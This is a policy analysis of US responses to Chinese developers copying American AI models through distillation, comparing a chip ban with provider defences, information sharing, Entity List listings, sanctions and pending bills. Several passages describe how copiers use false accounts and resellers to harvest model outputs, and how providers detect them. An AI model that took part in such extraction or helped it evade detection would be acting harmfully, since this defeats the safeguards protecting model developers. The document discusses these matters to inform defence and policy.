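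Opponents say a ban gives China the strongest possible reason to build its own chip industry, and that China will then need nothing from the United States. Some evidence supports them. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, even as overall investment in chips fell slightly, and puts state funding at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. Eric Xu of Huawei said this autumn that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Experts quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the November rule to strengthen Beijing's resolve even while it hurts Chinese developers. Moonshot's plan to approach Chinese chipmakers is a small example of how restrictions can push Chinese developers toward domestic chips.

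Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable US controls to provoke it. He adds that Beijing wanted independence in chips long before 2022 and would still want it if Washington sold it everything. This seems right about Beijing's motives, but it does not fully answer the point about Chinese companies, many of which would happily have kept using Nvidia chips. A better reply is that Huawei does not lack customers. If factory capacity limits its output, as the Council on Foreign Relations believes, more orders will raise its prices and investment for some years before they raise output much.

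Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. If the opponents are entirely right that a strict policy would make China's chip output grow fast and a transactional one would keep it slow, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. The strict policy would still give the United States a bigger lead in 2027, but it would leave Huawei stronger after 2030. The argument therefore depends on what happens in the 2030s, and people who think the next three years will decide the contest have little reason to accept it.

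Nvidia eventually sold H200s to China. None had arrived by April, but in the quarter that ended in October the company had $2.4 billion in revenue there from licensed chips of the H200's generation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government takes a 25% tariff on these sales, which would come to about $600 million for the quarter. The $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports that the company expects $130 billion in revenue next quarter, excluding China.

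Nvidia forecasts 12% growth in three months without one of its largest potential markets, so it is probably not short of buyers. This is consistent with ARI's claim in 2025 that American customers were waiting for every chip Nvidia could make. In the rental market, the price of an hour on a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19, while Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones (The Business Times). The price would probably have fallen further if Chinese customers had been indispensable. Huang, however, is concerned about the sales Nvidia might make in China over the next decade, which a quarterly report can't show.

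The same $2.4 billion meant far more to China than to Nvidia. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, it would buy 80,000 H200s. A year of sales at that pace would supply about as much 16-bit computing power as 140,000 B300s, which is close to the top of the estimated range for Huawei's total output in 2026. The strongest point in Gastfriend's favour on cost is that, by refusing the licences, the United States would give up a fiftieth of one company's revenue and deny China computing power comparable to its leading chipmaker's annual output.

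One argument for selling chips to China is that Washington keeps leverage over Chinese developers if they build everything on American chips and software, and loses it once they switch to Huawei. Oren Cass, the founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, signed ARI's 2025 letter against the H20 and gave the usual reply that American business leaders had long expected the transfer of technology to win them a lasting place in China, and "were duped" (MacKenzie, in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*). Chinese firms bought foreign products until they could make their own.

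Events in November support the ban's opponents more than Cass acknowledges. The rule on rented chips hurt Moonshot and others because they had come to depend on them. If the United States had closed that route in 2022, they might have adapted by now. But the leverage this dependence creates is useful only to a government willing to cut off the supply, and it works well only once. People who want to keep selling chips to preserve that leverage should be able to say when they would stop.

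China has leverage too. The Rhodium report of August calls it dominant in critical raw materials. Feith recounts that when Beijing threatened retaliation in 2025, the administration shelved a rule extending the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. A chip ban could provoke a similar threat, and might then cost the United States far more than Nvidia's lost sales. This is probably the largest cost a ban could have, but the sources on either side of the debate give no figure for it.

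A ban adds little if the chips are not being sold anyway. For most of 2026 Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H200, and according to Parekh's summary it is still blocking imports from Nvidia. Nvidia itself then stopped shipping the licensed chips on 17 November. Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang resigned, told investors about the halt and said that Nvidia had left Chinese data centres out of its forecast (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

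Neither decision is permanent. Huang returned as chief executive within days, and he has spent years arguing for sales to China. The Institute for Progress suggests that Beijing's restrictions may be a bargaining position, meant to win access to better chips. If so, Beijing could drop them as soon as it gets those chips or gives up hope of getting them, and a ban would matter in either case. The argument that a ban is redundant also undermines the other arguments against it, because a ban that blocks no sales cannot cost Nvidia much revenue or give Huawei many new customers.

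### What each side should expect in 2027

Few people in this debate have made testable forecasts, but their arguments imply some. The table lists these, assuming the November rule stays in force and no H200s are sold.

| | Late 2026 | If the supporters of controls are right | If the opponents are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best US and Chinese models | 3 to 6 months | 9 months or more by the end of 2027 | Little changed |
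| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Due around January at the usual pace | Mid-2027 or later | Early 2027 |
| Huawei's output of computing power | 1% to 4% of the American figure | Still a few percent | Growing fast enough to replace much of what China loses |
| Training on Chinese chips | DeepSeek reportedly failed with V4 | Confined to smaller models | A leading developer trains its best model this way |

A bad result in the first two rows would not necessarily refute the opponents' case. Most opponents accept that controls hurt in the short run and base their argument on Huawei's growth, which the last two rows test better. Supporters could attribute a narrow gap to continued smuggling. They would also have to consider lawful access, since Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

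A wider gap would not by itself show that the chip controls worked, because American companies tightened their defences against copying in the same few months. Comparing Chinese developers with one another would help more. Moonshot trains on rented Nvidia chips, while Z.AI has at least part of a data centre that no American rule can shut down, and both have lost much of their access to Claude and GPT. If the lack of chips holds developers back more than the defences against copying do, Moonshot should fall behind Z.AI during 2027. If both slip by about the same amount, those defences are probably the main cause.

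## Other responses to copying, compared with a chip ban

Even if a chip ban slowed Chinese developers, it could be the wrong response to copying if a cheaper or better-aimed measure would do as much. American companies can make their models harder to copy and warn one another about suspicious customers. The US government can cut particular companies off from American goods, services or money. These measures target copying or the companies that do it, while a ban would affect everyone in China who wants the chips.

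### Defences by the model providers

A provider can take steps to protect its own models without a new law. It can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns across accounts, hide its models' reasoning and close accounts that break its terms. In June CNAS credited such measures with exposing the major campaigns, but took the size of those campaigns as a sign that defences alone were not enough. Since September, however, tighter safeguards have reportedly helped to delay Z.AI and Moonshot. Losing all answers from American models might set Chinese developers back about as far as strict enforcement of chip controls would, but enforcement would also take chips from companies that don't copy.

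The main difficulty is telling copiers from honest customers, who vastly outnumber them. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers (about the number Anthropic linked to Alibaba), and an automatic check catches 90% of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 copiers' accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. The example is hypothetical, but every provider has some version of this problem. It can loosen the check and let more copying through, pay staff to review flagged accounts, or accept losing some honest customers.

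Good defences at one company can also push the copying elsewhere, as when Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. A developer can't monitor all use of its models, either. CNAS notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft serve many of these models directly, and that Amazon promises not to share its customers' inputs or the models' outputs with the developers. The cloud companies also have less reason to look for copying, because they can profit from whichever models their customers prefer, including Chinese ones.

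### Sharing warning signs

Comparing results across companies would help with both problems. In the example above, suppose a second company's check on the same customers catches 80% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the companies close only the accounts that both checks flag, they close 18,000 copiers' accounts and about 500 honest ones. The real benefit would be smaller, because the calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both will probably flag an honest business that generates a lot of data.

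US antitrust law makes companies wary of such cooperation. Because the developers are competitors, exchanging information about customers could amount to agreeing on whom to refuse. The Just Security contributor thinks narrow sharing would probably survive antitrust review, where a court would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But company lawyers would have to judge each case, and they tend to be cautious. Bloomberg reported in April that the members of the Frontier Model Forum were sharing little about distillation because of antitrust concerns.

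The government has solved a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress made this a legal exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. CNAS doubts that the exemption clearly covers distillation, because a copier uses a commercial service and need not break into a network or plant malware. CNAS and the Just Security contributor both want the two agencies to issue new guidance, and the contributor's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has formally requested it.

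The 2015 law may expire too soon to build on. It is due to lapse in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), though the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035.

Privacy law is a separate obstacle. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers and their messages. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own "rights or property", but nobody has settled whether this covers a warning to the whole industry. CNAS suggests that companies share account details, network origins and *hashes* of prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. By comparing hashes, two companies can find out that they have received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Internet companies already use this method to find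 copies of terrorist videos. CNAS also wants the Frontier Model Forum to admit xAI, which was not a member in June, because a copier can go to any developer outside the forum.

The government could tell companies what they can't find out themselves, such as who is behind a network of false accounts. CNAS would give this job to the NSA. In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. The institute would first have to define such an attack. Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind, at 5 to 10% of the American cost, until the US market falters and it can leap ahead. This overestimates Chinese developers' patience. Moonshot and Tencent complain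 of having too few chips, which would be surprising if they were holding back on purpose.

### The Entity List

BIS can already add a company that copies US AI models to its Entity List without waiting for Congress. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains. The committee doesn't need proof that would satisfy a criminal court, as the Megaspeed listing showed.

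A listing restricts what sellers may supply, but it might not stop an American AI company from answering the listed company's queries. According to CNAS, BIS doesn't treat cloud computing or answers from an API as items that the rules control. US providers would have to screen their customers for the listed name, but might still be free to serve the company.

The lack of a law against serving companies like Alibaba matters less than it seems. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, and the copiers it describes got in through resellers and false accounts. A provider that doesn't know it is serving Alibaba can't obey such a law any better than it can enforce its own terms. A legal ban would mainly affect cloud companies and intermediaries, which would have to check their customers more carefully if the government could punish them for failing to.

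Listing a company does not necessarily stop it from copying American models. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The company kept releasing large models, and it was evidently still copying American ones in 2026, since better safeguards against copying reportedly helped to delay GLM-5.5. The listing may have made its hardware more expensive or harder to get.

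CNAS also proposes listing the resellers that give Chinese developers access to US models. These businesses are easy to replace, because an operator can close one company and open another. One reseller treats banned accounts as a normal operating expense. CNAS therefore wants BIS to tell US companies to watch for new resellers that share staff, payment channels or infrastructure with listed ones.

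### Sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to forbid transactions and freeze property after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Unlike the Entity List, it can cover services. CNAS proposes an order limited to adversarial distillation, with two penalties. The lighter one would bar US companies from providing AI and cloud services to named foreign companies. The heavier one, *blocking*, would freeze a company's assets held by Americans and prohibit almost all dealings with it and with any business it owns at least half of. CNAS would start by blocking the resellers and denying services to the developers, then block the developers too if they kept copying.

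Blocking would also hurt American companies. Just Security's contributor, who favours these sanctions, concedes that they would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. A company that has already downloaded Kimi K3 can run it without paying Moonshot, but may not be able to buy support or a commercial licence if Moonshot is blocked. The contributor suggests giving companies time to wind down their dealings and issuing general licences, which give standing permission for a whole class of transactions.

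IEEPA also bars the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked an order against TikTok. A Chinese developer could argue that a model's answers or its published weights are informational materials too. The argument is weaker for a paid computing service obtained under a false name than for a video app, but it would still have some legal basis.

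The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 is narrower. It requires the president to penalise foreign companies that knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. The president must choose at least five penalties from a list that includes freezing assets and refusing export licences, though he can waive them in the national interest.

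Using this law against distillation would mean treating a model's answers, or what someone can learn from millions of them, as trade secrets. IAPS wants Congress to declare that any company officially identified as a copier has engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft. This would make penalties easier to impose, but Congress would also be deciding a legal question on which the copiers have a reasonable case.

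Just Security's contributor would rather leave penalties to the president's discretion, so he can use them as a bargaining tool. That works only if Chinese developers believe he might carry out the threat, and so far he has given them little reason to think so.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283 would turn these separate powers into a procedure. As the U.S. House of Representatives published it in April, the bill has the following main steps:

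- Within 180 days of enactment, officials would identify the foreign companies that had copied closed US models and the resellers that had helped them. They would also examine the methods, the damage and any help from foreign governments.
- Within 210 days, they would report to Congress and publish advice on defences. The Entity List committee would vote on whether to list companies identified as copiers or resellers.
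- Officials would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those found to have copied within the past year, and would update their report to Congress annually for three years.
- The president could block the property of identified companies under IEEPA, but would not have to.

The bill would also set up a confidential channel for US companies to report attacks to the Commerce Department. Its original text made the State Department responsible for the main assessment and the public list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee moved these jobs to Commerce on 22 April, then approved the bill 43 to 0.

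The process is slow by the industry's standards. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the first assessment would be due at the end of June 2027 and the vote a month later, long after Moonshot hopes to release Kimi K4.

The voting requirement also has a large gap. As introduced, the bill requires a vote only on companies identified in later, routine assessments, which cover attacks after the first assessment is complete. If officials took the full 180 days to complete the first assessment, the vote by day 210 would cover about a month of copying. The bill would not require a vote on companies for the campaigns they ran in 2025 and 2026, although BIS could still list them under its existing powers and the president could still sanction them. This gap is more likely a drafting mistake than a deliberate final warning, because CNAS and IAPS both describe the vote as covering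 every company the officials identify.

IAPS, which supports the bill, finds four other gaps:

- The bill does nothing about the antitrust and privacy problems that discourage companies from sharing information. IAPS would have officials investigate them as part of the assessment.
- It does not expressly let the Commerce Department pass companies' reports to other agencies, which would need them to decide on sanctions.
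- It does not stop federal agencies from using models made by the copiers.
- It does not define copying as trade secret theft, so the 2022 law would be harder to use.

The first gap is probably the most serious, because better sharing could stop some copying before it happens. The third would be the easiest to close, but closing it would affect the copiers' reputation more than their income.

Other critics worry about the people and companies that officials might accuse. Some experts want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the attackers list, according to the Taiwanese news service Sun Media. They fear that officials would rely on what AI companies tell them. Such a summary would be hard to write under the bill, because officials could not publish confidential information from a US company without its permission. An accused developer might then lose business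 over records that only its competitor and the government had seen.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the bill's cost to the government at only $35 million through 2031, and its workload at five full-time employees. The budget office also expects the cost to private companies to fall well below $214 million a year, the level at which Congress must consider the burden more formally. This seems inconsistent with industry groups' complaints about the work the bill would create for cloud companies. The budget office's estimate is low because it assumes that the bill would affect few people and companies. That is plausible if officials sanction a handful of resellers, but much less so if they block Alibaba.

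The bill is still not law. In the spring, Just Security's contributor thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version of the defence bill 219 to 206 on 22 July, while senators were still stuck on theirs. In October the two chambers were working to reconcile the texts. The unanimous committee vote on the copying bill shows that hardly anyone in Congress wants to defend the copying, but a popular bill can still wait a long time to be scheduled for a vote.

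### The Remote Access Security Act

A second bill, H.R. 2683, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. CNAS thinks this authority would cover inference APIs as well as rented chips, because a customer who queries Claude uses controlled chips in someone else's data centre. BIS could then forbid US companies to answer a listed developer's queries, which would close the gap in the Entity List.

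The same reading would make many ordinary online services subject to export law, since more and more of them run on AI chips. BIS would have to write careful limits, and it would still have to deal with customers who use false names. In June, CNAS was asking Congress to pass the bill. BIS apparently still lacked the power in November, since it based its rented-chip rule on shipments of hardware and changes in how that hardware is used. That rule does part of what the bill would do, but it doesn't cover queries.

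In June, Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would help most with companies that already want to cooperate.

### What the administration has done

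The administration has had most of these powers all along but has made little use of them against copying. In June, Reuters revealed that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 Chinese companies for the Entity List in 2025, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, and that the administration had held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that the committee's approval normally leads to a listing. US officials' stated objection to DeepSeek was that it supported China's military and intelligence services. The committee had also acted before Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, so the delay was not a judgment on the evidence of copying.

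China's foreign ministry responded to the report by repeating its opposition to such lists. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay a positive sign for US-China relations. Both governments evidently saw the listings as something to bargain over.

On 21 July, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies" (quoted in Global Times, *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios announced that Moonshot had done this. In September, three US agencies accused six developers by name. By the government's own account, Bessent's condition had been met twice, but in mid-November Hansen was still asking for the accused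 developers to be put on the Entity List. BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the list on 23 November, but it cited the risk of chip diversion rather than copying.

One reason for the hesitation may be that the two governments planned talks on AI for September. Another is the risk of retaliation. After the September accusations, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It had already retaliated on 22 June, when it put ten American companies on its export control list in response to a longer US list of companies that allegedly serve China's military. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) names drone makers, defence contractors and the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among the ten. Chinese exporters may no longer sell these companies *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian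 and military uses, and no one abroad may pass such goods from China on to them.

In that case Beijing responded to the list with one of its own. If it keeps matching the scale of US measures, sanctions on two or three developers would bring a limited response, while a general chip ban could bring a broader one, perhaps on raw materials. But the target of a measure also matters to Beijing. It has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200, so a formal US ban on that chip might offend it less than blocking Alibaba, one of China's largest companies.

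### The tools compared

| Tool | Target | Speed | Cost to US firms | Effect on lawful users | Proof of copying needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider defences | Suspicious accounts | Days or weeks | Staff and lost customers | Identity checks, some wrongful bans | Suspicion |
| Sharing warning signs | The same accounts at several companies | Weeks, once guidance exists | Low | Some loss of privacy | Suspicion |
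| Entity List | Named developers and resellers | Weeks, if the White House agrees | Screening and lost sales | Disrupts the listed firm's honest business too | Reasonable cause to see a security risk |
| IEEPA sanctions | Named developers and resellers | Weeks after an order | High if they block a large developer | Could disrupt US users of its models | Evidence against each firm |
| 2022 trade secrets law | Firms that steal trade secrets or profit from the theft | Months | Similar to IEEPA | Similar to IEEPA | Knowing theft of trade secrets |
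| H.R. 8283 | Copiers and resellers that officials identify | About seven months after enactment | Low, unless large sanctions follow | Depends on the sanction | An official finding against each firm |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote users of controlled chips | Needs a law, then a rule | Depends on the rule | Potentially wide | None |
| Chip ban | Every buyer in China | Almost at once | About 2% of Nvidia's revenue at the autumn rate of sales | Firms that never copied lose chips | None |

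Much of a chip ban's appeal is that officials wouldn't have to reveal intelligence, trace false accounts or decide whether a model's answers are trade secrets (see the last column).

For the same reason, a ban would also affect organizations that have done nothing wrong. Tencent is not among the six developers that US agencies accuse of copying, and a Chinese hospital or university that wants H200s has probably never copied Claude. Someone who wants the ban because of China's military may accept this, since any chip in the country could end up in military use, but it is much harder to justify as a response to copying.

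A ban also does little to deter. Copying pays for a developer as long as

B > C + p × S

where B is the benefit, C the cost, p the chance that the United States will punish it and S the loss if it does. Suppose copying is worth $100 million to a developer and costs it $20 million. If the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the punishment has to threaten a loss of more than $800 million to change its mind. Sanctions can raise both p and S. A chip ban lowers B, because copied answers are worth less to a developer that can't train on them, but it adds nothing to the expected punishment. A developer that stopped copying would not get its chips back.

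A ban would somewhat weaken later sanctions, since a company that has already lost access to US chips has less to fear from the Entity List. The two measures together would therefore achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. The loss is small while few chips are reaching China, and it hardly affects full blocking sanctions, which threaten a company's access to dollars and foreign customers.

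Gastfriend asked for a ban in addition to the defences that Kratsios had promised, and there is a stronger case for putting those defences first. They are quick, they mostly affect the copiers, and they already seem to be delaying Chinese models. Clear guidance on antitrust and privacy would strengthen them at almost no cost. If the defences work, a ban would do little more to prevent copying itself. It would do more to hinder developers that American companies fail to catch, or that have already collected the answers they need, because those developers still need chips to train their models.
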